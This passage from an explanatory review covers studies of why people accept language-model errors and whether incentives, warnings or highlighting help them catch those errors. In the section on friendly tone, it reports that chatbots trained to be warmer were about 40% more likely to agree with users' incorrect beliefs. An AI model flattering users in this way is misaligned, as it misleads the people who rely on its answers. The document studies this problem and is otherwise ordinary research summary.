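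Across both groups, the model's guess was wrong 192 times, and participants answered correctly in 72 of those cases (37.5%). In 20 of the 72, the model argued for the correct answer despite its wrong guess, so the participant had no error to catch. In another 40, participants drew contradictory statements out of the model or worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways.

### Whether readers can check the explanation

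The LSAT students had the whole argument in front of them, whereas the people who read only ChatGPT's explanations of Wikipedia claims had to take its facts on trust. The results may conflict because explanations help readers who can check them against the material in front of them, but mislead readers who lack the facts needed to check them. The benefit of sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this.

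Si and colleagues' experiment allows a more direct test of whether having the material in view makes explanations helpful, because it compared people given the explanation, the paragraphs, both or neither. On the claims ChatGPT got wrong, adding the explanation lowered accuracy from 54% to 43% among people with the paragraphs, and from 49% to 35% among people without them. The explanation therefore reduced accuracy by about as much in both cases (11 and 14 points), although groups of 16 are too small to measure either loss precisely.

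People who had both ChatGPT's explanation and the paragraphs read the paragraphs. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, and when they correctly overruled ChatGPT, 64% of their reasons came from the paragraphs. But a source is much less useful than the specific sentence that settles a claim, and these readers had to search some 1,900 words for each one. For nearly one claim in five, the paragraphs lacked part of the evidence.

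The visual puzzles are also hard to reconcile with the idea, since everything needed to check an explanation was on the screen. But students who worked alone solved only a quarter of those puzzles, so many of them probably couldn't have checked the explanations.

On the exam problems, participants who said they knew the solution correctly judged 80% of the answers shown without explanations and 62% to 79% of those shown with them. Participants who said they couldn't solve the problem correctly judged 47% of the answers without explanations and 51% to 59% of those with them. Explanations seemed to help the people who were least able to check them, perhaps because the others didn't need help. These subgroups are small, so the difference may not replicate.

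The results better fit a narrower idea, that an explanation helps a reader catch an error if it contains a flaw the reader can recognise, such as a contradiction or a bad step in an argument they can follow. Even then, the reader may miss it. Most people adopted Theta's contradictory answers, and the professionals in Friedman and colleagues' experiment often accepted conclusions that contradicted the reasoning above them.

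No experiment has yet tested this version by giving the same people explanations from the same model for both kinds of question. The LSAT study and Si and colleagues' experiment differed in whether readers could check the explanation, but also in their participants and models. The LSAT study used students and a 2025 model, while Si and colleagues used crowdworkers and a 2023 model.

More time and internet access don't necessarily solve the problem either. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban. For each question they read a reasoned answer by GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. By the end they were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong.

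The researchers attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains some true statements, and participants may have become surer of its conclusion each time they confirmed a true one. Similarly, a reviewer who confirms the tenant's name, the rent and the address in a lease summary could come to trust the notice period.

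Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. The list did not help them, as they answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 74% for those without it. Experts thought that only about 40% of the points would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who started from GPT-4's reasoning, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. In a group of ten, the high scores may reflect two unusually good researchers, but they show that most of the right answers could be found online. On average, the freelancers who read GPT-4's answer first did no better than if they had accepted it without any research.

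## Why fluent wrong answers are accepted

The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study had about 20 minutes per question and could use the internet, yet they still became surer of GPT-4's wrong answers. A shortage of time or sources therefore can't fully explain why people accept errors. Researchers have suggested that readers may mistake good prose for knowledge, treat a chatbot as they would an honest person, or take a confident tone as evidence. Some acceptance may be sensible, because checking takes time and most answers are right.

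These explanations apply to different steps in a reader's decision. *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates three things that researchers often confuse: scepticism (recognising that an answer is wrong or may need checking), verification (checking it against other sources) and reliance (using it in a decision). A reviewer may doubt the notice period in a lease summary but send it anyway because the client is waiting. Another may have no doubts about the summary but check it against the lease because the office rules require it. Several of the experiments below measure none of these directly. Participants rate how credible an answer seems, and someone who gives a low rating may still use the answer.

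### Good prose as a sign of knowledge

A person's clear explanation is some evidence that they understand the subject. The same inference is unreliable for a language model, which can produce false sentences as fluently as true ones. Readers who judge a model's answers by their clarity will trust wrong answers too much.

Communication scientists in the Netherlands found that people rated an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

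However, these two systems could receive equal ratings in several ways. The table shows three, with invented ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Possible pattern | Curt, correct | Curt, false | Fluent, correct | Fluent, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency raises every rating | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Fluency hides errors | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither wording nor accuracy matters | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the first row, readers take a point off for errors and add a point for fluency. They tell correct answers from false ones equally well in both styles, so fluency changes only their response bias. In the second row, they notice errors in curt answers but not in fluent ones, so fluency reduces their sensitivity. According to the university's headline, the false system was rated highly because of its fluent language, which fits the first two rows but not the third.

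Comparing the fluent, false system with the curt, correct one can't show which of the first two patterns is right, because the two systems come out equal under both patterns.

Credibility ratings also don't measure how many errors people noticed. A reader can spot a wrong date and still rate the system as credible overall.

### Text that feels like a conversation

In conversation, people normally assume that the other person is trying to tell the truth, an expectation the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quality. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a chatbot may trigger the same expectation, even though readers know it is a machine.

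In two experiments with 1,222 participants in total, each participant received short general-knowledge passages in one of three randomly assigned formats: an encyclopedia article, a video of a chatbot typing out its reply, or speech from a voice assistant. The information was identical in all three formats. Half of the passages were accurate, and the rest contained factual errors, contradictions or both. Participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each passage was.

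Overall, people rated the accurate passages as more credible than the inaccurate ones, and a larger gap between the ratings means they told the two apart better. The gap was smaller for the voice assistant than for the article in both experiments. For the chatbot, it was smaller than for the article in the second experiment (p = 0.029), but not clearly so in the first (p = 0.212). According to the paper's abstract, people detected inaccuracies better in static text than with either kind of conversational agent, but the first experiment does not clearly support that claim for chatbots.

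In the first experiment, the passages carried the names of Wikipedia, ChatGPT and Alexa. In the second, about half the participants saw or heard versions without a brand, and removing it made no clear difference. The effect therefore doesn't seem to depend on what people think of ChatGPT or Wikipedia.

Anderl and colleagues also asked participants how easy the information was to understand and how much they felt they were interacting with an intelligent being. The table gives their average answers on seven-point scales.

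| | Article | Chatbot | Voice assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand, experiment 1 | 5.97 | 5.95 | 5.61 |
| Easy to understand, experiment 2 | 5.90 | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Like an intelligent being, experiment 1 | 2.49 | 3.72 | 3.41 |
| Like an intelligent being, experiment 2 | 2.56 | 3.53 | 3.26 |

These figures count against one version of the fluency explanation, in which people believe whatever is easy to understand. Participants found the chatbot's text about as easy to understand as the article, so ease can't explain why they were worse at judging it in the second experiment. They found the voice assistant hardest to understand, yet rated its information as more credible than the article's. Individuals who found the information easier to understand tended to find it more credible, so ease may still matter when the wording differs, as it did in the Radboud experiment.

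The sense of dealing with an intelligent being fits the results better, because it was stronger for both conversational formats. But participants reported it after rating all the passages, so those who had already believed the chatbot may have described it as more intelligent for that reason. Participants also only watched or listened, without asking anything, and a video of text being typed sets the reader's pace, unlike an article.

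People might believe a chatbot's answer more readily because it is conversational or because it comes from an AI. To separate these explanations, *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) also tested forum posts, which are conversational but come from people. Each of the 405 participants read four short health texts as an online article, a conversation with ChatGPT or a forum post. Two texts were true, including one explaining that vitamin C doesn't prevent infections. Of the two false texts, one promoted drinking one's own urine as therapy and the other claimed that 80% of patients with high blood pressure don't need drugs.

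Participants could generally tell the true texts from the false ones, but both the ChatGPT format and the forum format raised the credibility of the false texts. Trust in AI can't explain the forum's effect, so the conversational format is a more likely cause. Forum posts may also gain credibility because they seem to report other people's experiences. Only two of the texts were false, so the result could depend on those particular claims. The researchers also excluded 49 people who misidentified the format afterwards, so the findings apply to readers who noticed where the information appeared to come from.

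### A talkative assistant and a button for checking

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar varied how conversational a chatbot was. They told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, but its replies were scripted and contained false claims. One was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, Penn State, 2026). The more conversational version greeted participants, made small talk, referred back to details from earlier in the chat and displayed its replies letter by letter (*Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье*, in the Russian newspaper Век, 2026).

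Participants trusted the more conversational version of the assistant more, although its style did not make them more inclined to see it as accurate or objective. Liao and Sundar attribute the added trust to a weakening of the *negative machine heuristic*, the belief that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions.

The researchers could randomly assign the style but not the belief, so the link between the belief and trust is only a correlation. The assistant's claims were also always false, so the experiment could not test whether a chatty style raises trust in true claims by just as much, which would be a shift in response bias. Anderl and colleagues' design is better for testing this because it included accurate passages.

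Liao and Sundar also randomly assigned each participant to one of four arrangements for checking the assistant's claims:

- no option to check;
- a visual cue alone, which McVerry describes as a small warning icon and Век as a button that did not work;
- a button that participants had to click before they could continue;
- a button that they could click or ignore.

The cue alone had almost no effect on trust. People who clicked a button rated the information as less credible and trusted the assistant less. Of the 122 people who could choose whether to click, 61 did. They may have been suspicious from the start, so their lower ratings don't prove that checking changed their minds. That objection doesn't apply to the people who had to click, because they were randomly assigned to that group.

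Even if every click on an optional button had revealed that the claim was false, only half of these participants would have found out that way. The share could be much lower in daily use, given that few people in the Reuters Institute's survey regularly clicked through to sources.

Each participant submitted a single question and got a false answer, so every check gave evidence against the assistant. At work, most checks confirm the answer. A reviewer who has checked 20 times and found nothing wrong may stop checking, but the experiment was too short to show this. It still gives a reason to make checking part of the procedure when a claim matters, rather than rely on readers to get suspicious.

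A friendly tone can also mislead readers about accuracy. The University of Oxford (2026) reports that chatbots trained to be warmer had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as giving medical advice and correcting conspiracy claims. They were also around 40% more likely to agree with users' incorrect beliefs. These errors are especially hard to catch because the user already believes them. In Chanda and colleagues' study, when a physician and the AI system both started with a wrong answer, the physician never arrived at the correct one.

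In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, however, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin report that politeness made users less susceptible to a chatbot's errors. They varied the chatbot's etiquette in an experiment with a difficult quiz. Politeness differs from warmth or small talk. For example, a polite chatbot might offer an answer as a suggestion, which could make it easier to disagree. Designers therefore can't assume that people would catch more errors if a chatbot were blunt.

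### Assured wording and long answers

A model that answers a multiple-choice question computes a probability for each option. It may give option B 55% and option C 40%, then write "The answer is B" with the same kind of justification it would give at 98%. The reader sees only the answer and the justification, so they can't tell how uncertain the model was.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people how likely a model's answers were to be right and measured two gaps between people and the model. The *calibration gap* is the difference between people's confidence in the answers and the model's own confidence. The *discrimination gap* is the difference in how well people and the model's internal probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones.

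People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. Adjusting the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence reduced both effects.

That last result is strong evidence that wording matters, because the researchers changed how sure the explanations sounded and people's judgements changed accordingly. But the remedy depends on the model's internal probabilities being reliable. If a model gives 98% to a wrong answer, wording that reflects the 98% will mislead the reader. The study also measured people's confidence, not what they would do with the answer.

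Answer length may affect confidence and error detection differently. In Friedman and colleagues' study, professionals detected more errors in medium-length answers than in short or long ones, although the difference was uncertain.

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) used models to generate text that varied in assertiveness and asked annotators to report several kinds of error. The annotators tended to under-report factual errors, and they were less likely to spot them when the text was assertive. Because they were told to look for mistakes, their task was closer to a reviewer's job than rating credibility is. But they were crowdworkers, and an assertive tone may have less influence on a specialist who knows the facts.

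Training a model on human approval can also raise the share of its wrong answers that people accept.

A chatbot that sounds too confident can put some people off. Aalborg University describes an experiment in which 24 participants rated confident answers as more credible and more often chose the chatbot as their main source when it sounded confident. But some became sceptical when it seemed overly confident and couldn't support its answers, and others found it more honest when it expressed uncertainty. The sample is too small to show how common each reaction is, but the results suggest that an assertive tone works partly because people don't notice it.

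### Belief by default

In the explanations so far, something in the answer persuades the reader, but people may also accept statements simply because nothing stops them. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero describe two theories of this kind. In the *Spinozan model*, named after the philosopher Baruch Spinoza, people believe a statement as soon as they understand it, and rejecting it is a separate, later step that takes time and attention. In *truth-default theory*, people treat what they are told as true until a cue, such as a sign of deception, makes them suspicious.

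If rejection takes extra time, a deadline should make people accept more errors. Experiments on time limits only partly support this. Shaw and Nave's 30-second limit barely changed how often people followed wrong advice, but in Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, people under time pressure followed more bad recommendations. A deadline also makes it harder to work out the right answer, so none of these experiments isolates the step of rejecting a statement after understanding it.

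Truth-default theory fits the experiments with contradictory explanations fairly well. In Chen and colleagues' study, people gave the same answer as the assistant less often when its explanation contradicted itself, as the theory predicts if contradictions can trigger suspicion. The theory explains less well why most people still gave that answer, unless many of them didn't notice the contradiction.

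In a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants, cited by Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, people were more likely to reject true information online than to accept false information. Readers of model answers, including Nahar and colleagues' participants, have generally shown the opposite tendency. People may expect a news story to be written with an agenda but see no motive for a chatbot to deceive them. If so, whether they trust information by default depends on its source.

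### When it is sensible to skip the check

People follow timetables, dictionaries and experienced colleagues without checking them because these sources are usually right and checking would take more effort than it saved. Some participants in Si and colleagues' experiment similarly said they followed ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic themselves.

Whether a check is worth making depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, s the share of errors that a check catches, L the loss if someone acts on a wrong answer, and k the cost of the check. Checking pays on average when

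p × s × L > k

Suppose 5% of answers are wrong, and a check costs $10 of staff time and catches 80% of the errors. The check is worth doing if an error would cost more than $250, which is 10 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8). Skipping it makes sense for a restaurant's opening hours, where a mistake means a wasted trip, but not for the notice period in a lease, where a mistake could cost three months' rent. If only 1% of answers are wrong, the threshold rises to $1,250, so people should check a more accurate model less often.

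The calculation requires the error rate for the specific question, which may be far from the model's average. In the broadcasters' study, 9% of the answers about the number of World Cup hosts had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 47% of the answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. If those were error rates, the same $10 check would be worthwhile when an error would cost more than $139 on the first question, or more than $27 on the second. A reader who trusts the model equally on both questions will check the harder one too little.

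Readers also need feedback to learn how reliable a source is. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, people who received no feedback were more than twice as likely as those who did to give up a correct answer on the advice of a source that had already been wrong four times. Reviewers at work often get no feedback either, because an error they approved may come to light months later or never.

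A careful reader might trust only the answers that sound sure. This works well with a colleague who hesitates when unsure, but with a language model it works only if wrong answers sound less sure than right ones.

In this example, a model gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and each uncaught error costs $500. The model sounds hesitant in 200 answers and confident in the other 800. In the first case below, the hesitant answers include 40 of the 50 errors. In the second, errors are equally common in hesitant and confident answers, so the hesitant ones include only 10. The table gives the total cost of checks and uncaught errors, assuming again that checks cost $10 each and catch 80% of errors.

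| What the reader checks | Hesitation is a good sign of error | Hesitation tells the reader nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Only the hesitant answers | $11,000 | $23,000 |
| Everything | $15,000 | $15,000 |

If hesitation is a good sign of error, checking only the hesitant answers is the cheapest policy. The reader spends $2,000 on checks, and the 18 errors that get through cost $9,000. If hesitation is unrelated to error, the same policy lets 42 errors through and costs $8,000 more than checking everything. The source is still right 95% of the time, but the reader is wrong to treat its confident tone as a reason to skip the check.

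Real models probably fall somewhere between the two columns. The discrimination gap in Steyvers and colleagues' study suggests that a model's ordinary wording is a weaker sign of which answers are wrong than its internal probabilities are. In Kim and colleagues' think-aloud study, participants were on average about as confident in the wrong answers they adopted as in the right ones. For readers like these, their own confidence would be a poor guide to which answers to check.

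In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus surveys the strategies people use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources, and argues that chatbots present a new kind of challenge. A reader can often judge an unfamiliar website by its author, its publisher's reputation, or signs of carelessness in the text. But a chatbot answers questions about leases, medicine and football in the same even style, and its competence in one subject is weak evidence of its competence in another.

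The argument for reasonable trust also depends on the person who does the checking bearing the loss from an error. In an office, reviewers spend their own time on checks, while the client or employer often bears most of the loss. If an uncaught error costs the firm $500 but leaves the reviewer with only an awkward conversation and an hour of rework, worth perhaps $100, then at a 5% error rate a check that catches any error saves the firm $25 on average and the reviewer $5. The reviewer therefore does best to skip a check that takes between $5 and $25 worth of time, even though the firm would want it made.

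## Incentives, warnings and highlighting

A firm that wants its reviewers to check more than they have reason to could pay them for each correct answer. Shaw and Nave combined such payments with immediate feedback in their third experiment with reasoning puzzles.

The study recruited 450 people through Prolific and randomly assigned 238 of them to earn 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer. These participants also learned after every puzzle whether their answer was right. The other 212 got neither bonus nor feedback. Everyone could consult an assistant that was sometimes wrong, except on one puzzle, which they had to solve alone.

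| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice overridden, once consulted | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Right advice rejected, once consulted | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Correct answers when the assistant was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct answers when the assistant was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct answers on the puzzle without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |

The bonus and feedback more than doubled the share of wrong advice that people overrode, and people also rejected less of the right advice. If an override counts as a detection, d′ rose from 0.3 to 1.2, while c fell only from 1.0 to 0.8. Participants became much better at telling wrong advice from right, and a general rise in suspicion could not have produced a gain this large. They still followed 58% of the wrong advice they asked for.

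Part of the improvement was unrelated to the assistant. The group with the bonus and feedback also did 22 points better than the other group on the puzzle without AI, where knowing that the assistant was unreliable can't have helped. They may have tried harder, or the feedback may have taught them that the obvious answer to such a puzzle is usually wrong. Either would also help them notice the assistant's errors.

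Participants' average confidence was about the same whether the assistant was right or wrong, and neither the bonus nor the feedback clearly changed it. They rated their confidence after each answer, before any feedback, and averaged 82% on puzzles where they could use the assistant and 78% on the one where they could not.

### Payment without feedback

Shaw and Nave varied the bonus and the feedback together, so their experiment can't show which one mattered. Separating the effects would require two more groups, one with only the bonus and one with only the feedback.

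Other experiments suggest that feedback accounted for much of the effect. In Marcoccia and colleagues' study, payment alone had only a modest effect on the accuracy of participants with AI. In Jones and colleagues' study, feedback alone more than halved the share of participants who gave up a correct answer to follow a consistently wrong adviser. The tasks differed too much to compare the two effects directly.

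*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that paying raters a bonus for accuracy had even less effect. When raters saw the AI's judgements, the bonus did not appear to reduce overreliance, and it did not significantly raise overall accuracy. Among raters who worked without AI help, those with a bonus correctly judged 67.1% of the items that the AI got wrong, compared with 61.4% for those without one (p = 0.049). Because these raters hadn't seen the AI's judgements, this shows better performance on hard items rather than better detection of the AI's mistakes.

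The form of the payment matters too. According to *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), people overrely on AI partly because the usual arrangements give them little reason to think for themselves. In an experiment with 180 participants, what the paper calls dynamic incentives reduced overreliance and improved results, but static ones led people to pursue the reward at the expense of good decisions. An office that paid a fixed sum for every error reported could easily have the same problem, because reviewers would earn more by reporting doubtful cases, and false alarms would rise.

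Reviewers at work rarely get immediate feedback, but an employer could provide it by planting known errors in a few drafts, telling reviewers at once whether they had caught them, and removing the errors before the drafts went out. This would also let the employer measure how often its staff catch errors. But reviewers might learn to recognise only the kinds of error the employer plants, and none of the experiments above tested such a scheme with language models.

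### Marking doubtful figures

A general warning, such as the label that Nahar and colleagues tested, applies to every sentence, so it does not show readers where to look for errors. Highlighting is meant to do so by colouring the passages most likely to be wrong.

The largest effect comes from an experiment on choosing cars. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) had 120 online workers decide which of two sport utility vehicles had more cargo space relative to its length. They made three such choices using a search tool built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The tool's answers were largely right for the first two choices. For the third, its first answer often contained a wrong measurement, typically the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down.

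One group saw plain text, a second saw low-confidence measurements in red, and a third also saw high-confidence measurements in green. The groups did about equally well on the first two choices. On the third, 26% of the plain-text group picked the right vehicle, compared with 53% of the red group and 58% of the red-and-green group.

Highlighting worked mainly by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Spatharioti and colleagues looked at participants who requested the whole comparison in their first query. With plain text, 2 of 19 asked a meaningful follow-up question when the answer was right, and 2 of 19 when it was wrong. With highlighting, 5 of 24 did so when the answer was right and 15 of 31 when it was wrong. Follow-up questions took extra time, but people shown highlighting asked them mostly when the answer was wrong.

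The researchers made the marks unusually reliable. They gave the tool the true measurements for every query except the first one in the third choice, so its errors were marked in red and a second query would usually return the right figure. An ordinary model may repeat its mistake when asked again. The result therefore shows how people respond to accurate marks when checking is easy, but it rests on a single difficult choice.

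Even under these conditions, more than four in ten people who saw the marks chose the wrong vehicle. In the team's earlier experiment, 93% of people who used an ordinary search engine chose correctly on a similarly difficult comparison, against 47% of those who used a model-based tool. That tool ran on GPT-3.5, so the figures from the two experiments aren't directly comparable. People took longer with the search engine, averaging 3.4 minutes per choice against 1.6 minutes with the model.

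### Labels on whole answers

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, found much weaker effects in a far larger experiment. Each of 5,151 American adults saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong; one wrong answer recommended watering a snake plant every day. Some participants saw no label, while others saw a confidence rating in words or percentages, icons for sources, or source icons with a sentence about how far the sources agreed.

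Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Answers with a high-confidence label averaged 3.77, and those with a low-confidence label averaged 3.62. Among the people who saw these labels, right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. Most people evidently couldn't tell whether the answer was right, and the label changed their ratings only slightly.

The low-confidence label lowered ratings of right and wrong answers by about the same amount, which looks like a small shift in response bias. Warren and colleagues attached the labels regardless of whether the answer was right, so the labels could not have helped anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

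Differences in design explain much of the gap between the two experiments. The car buyers had a decision to make, saw a mark on the specific number that was wrong, and could check it with one more query. Warren and colleagues' participants saw a label for the whole answer on a static picture and had nothing to decide. The researchers note that they measured perceptions and not behaviour, so a label might still lead someone to look up a claim before acting on it.

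Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, did measure behaviour. They gave 400 people two logic questions from the LSAT and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to count by eye. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o that was right about half the time, and answered again. A control group saw the plain advice. For the others, the advice had one of three changes:

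- a sentence reminding them to verify the information;
- highlighting on words that the model had been unsure of;
- an argument that supported an answer without stating it, so that the reader had to work it out.

On the logic questions, highlighting and the unstated answer both made people significantly less likely to switch to wrong advice. They also seemed to make people less likely to accept right advice, though that drop could be due to chance. Only the plain reminder clearly improved the balance between these two effects, as people both adopted less wrong advice and rejected less right advice. None of the three improved that balance for the jars, and people took significantly longer when the answer was unstated.

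The evidence is too weak to conclude that a reminder works better than highlighting. The result for the reminder depends on two logic questions, and no group's overall accuracy differed clearly from the control group's. Highlighting the words in which a model had low confidence may also be a poor way to show where an argument fails, because a model can have low confidence in its choice between two synonyms and high confidence in a false premise.

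### What highlighting does to the unmarked text

Highlighting can't mark every error, and readers may think unmarked text is correct. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed assumed that a very confident chatbot had already "double-checked" its answer.

*Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2024) describes an experiment at the consulting firm Accenture that deliberately included some unmarked errors. Business researchers at the firm had 70 hours to write two short company profiles. They started from text by ChatGPT, could use as much of it as they liked, and could consult any source. One group saw the text without highlighting. A second saw possible errors highlighted in orange and, below the text, a list in blue of information the model had left out. A third also saw purple highlighting on passages that were probably correct because they matched the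 request and known sources.

People without highlighting missed 31% more errors in the first profile than people with it, and 10% more in the second. The effect on omissions was larger. People detected 17% of omissions without highlighting, 54% when errors and omissions were marked, and 48% when the purple marks were added.

About half of the omissions still went undetected in the groups that had a list of missing information below the text. Some participants may never have read the list, and others may have decided that an item wasn't worth including, since they were free to write the profile as they wished. The finished profiles were 60% to 80% identical to ChatGPT's text in every group, which suggests that many people edited the draft lightly.

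The purple marks slowed people down with no visible benefit. People who had them took 43% longer on the first profile and 61% longer on the second than people without highlighting. For people who saw only errors and omissions highlighted, the difference in time was not statistically significant. At these rates, a fully highlighted draft would be faster than writing without AI only if working from a plain draft took less than about 70% of the time needed without AI for the first profile, or 62% for the second.

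The article gives no separate detection rate for the errors that the researchers left unmarked. The published results therefore don't show whether highlighting draws attention away from the rest of the text, although the experiment was well suited to test this. The article also gives no false alarm rate, so we don't know how often people removed a correct statement because it was highlighted in orange.

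There is some indirect evidence that readers are less vigilant when an interface marks errors for them. Leiser, Eckhardt and colleagues (2024), in *HILL*, built an interface that marks suspected errors in ChatGPT's answers and asked 17 people to compare it with the ordinary one. Participants reported being less critical of the factual statements in the marked version, averaging 3.8 on a seven-point scale against 5.1 for ordinary ChatGPT. Leiser and colleagues acknowledge that this could increase overreliance whenever the tool misses an error, and that they did not measure the tool's effect on behaviour.

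In a test with 128 questions, the tool flagged something in 24 of the 38 wrong answers (63%) and 28 of the 90 correct ones (31%). Newer tools may do better, but *SpanUQ* (2026) points out that tools that look for signs of uncertainty do worst on errors that a model repeats with confidence, so readers who trust unmarked text are most likely to miss those errors.

A tool like this can still help on balance. Suppose a reader catches 40 of 100 errors without marks. If the tool marks 63 of them and the reader catches 80% of those, that is about 50.

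- If the reader stays as alert as before and catches 40% of the 37 unmarked errors, the total is about 65.
- If the reader relaxes and catches only 10% of the unmarked errors, it is about 54.
- If the reader relaxes and the tool marks only 40 of the 100 errors, it is 38, slightly worse than with no tool.

Whether highlighting helps depends on how many errors it covers and how much less carefully people read because of it. None of these experiments directly measured the drop in care.

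Highlighting the evidence for an answer can make people less likely to detect errors. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged whether a model's answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct. Some saw the facts supporting each answer highlighted. They spent nearly 25% less time per answer than students who saw the same kind of reasoning without highlighting, and correctly accepted 84% of the right answers instead of 79%. But the highlighting made wrong answers look well supported too, and these students detected only 55% of them, fewer than the other students did.

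Readers who have missed an error may still respond when someone points it out. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), people who had rated a faulty answer as accurate trusted the model less after they saw the answer's errors colour-coded. The researchers wrote both the answer and the scores by hand, so they controlled how accurate the colours were.

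### Comparing the measures

The table shows the change each measure produced relative to the comparison group in the same experiment. Blank cells mean there is no figure to compare.

| Measure | Experiment | Detection | False alarms | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus and immediate feedback | Shaw and Nave | 20% → 42% | 12% → 8% | |
| Warning label, minor errors | Nahar and colleagues | 25% → 32% | 9% → 8% | |
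| Warning label, major errors | Nahar and colleagues | 48% → 57% | 9% → 8% | |
| Arguments for both answers | Si and colleagues | 35% → 56% | 13% → 27% | |
| Red marks on doubtful figures | Spatharioti and colleagues | 26% → 53% (right choices) | no clear change | somewhat longer |
| Red and green marks | Spatharioti and colleagues | 26% → 58% (right choices) | no clear change | somewhat longer |
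| Errors and omissions marked | MIT Sloan Management Review | 17% → 54% (omissions) | | no clear change |
| The same, with likely correct text marked | MIT Sloan Management Review | 17% → 48% (omissions) | | 43% and 61% longer |
| Supporting facts marked | *HoT* | lower, at 55% | 21% → 16% | nearly 25% shorter |

The rows measure different things, so a larger change doesn't mean a more effective intervention. For example, catching an omission from a list is easier than finding a false statement in plain text. The car buyers' 26% was low because the tool steered them towards the wrong vehicle.

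The bonus with feedback and the two-sided arguments each raised detection by about 21 or 22 points, but the bonus with feedback lowered false alarms, while the two-sided arguments doubled them. This is why d′ rose so much more with the bonus and feedback in Shaw and Nave's experiment.

The gaps in the last column matter as much. A bonus may work by getting people to spend longer on each answer, in which case an employer would pay for the extra time as well as the bonus. Giving reviewers more time for the same work might then achieve part of the gain, although participants in Zhi and colleagues' study made little use of extra time when they had a model from the start.

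Participants also encountered these measures for the first time, and only for a single session or a couple of tasks. Bo and colleagues warn of *alarm fatigue*, in which people learn to ignore warnings that usually prove unfounded. This is likely when errors are rare. If Leiser and colleagues' tool kept the same detection and false-alarm rates on 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, it would flag about 32 of the wrong answers and about 296 of the correct ones. Only about one in ten flagged answers would contain an error, and a reviewer who checked the first few dozen without finding one might stop looking at the flags.
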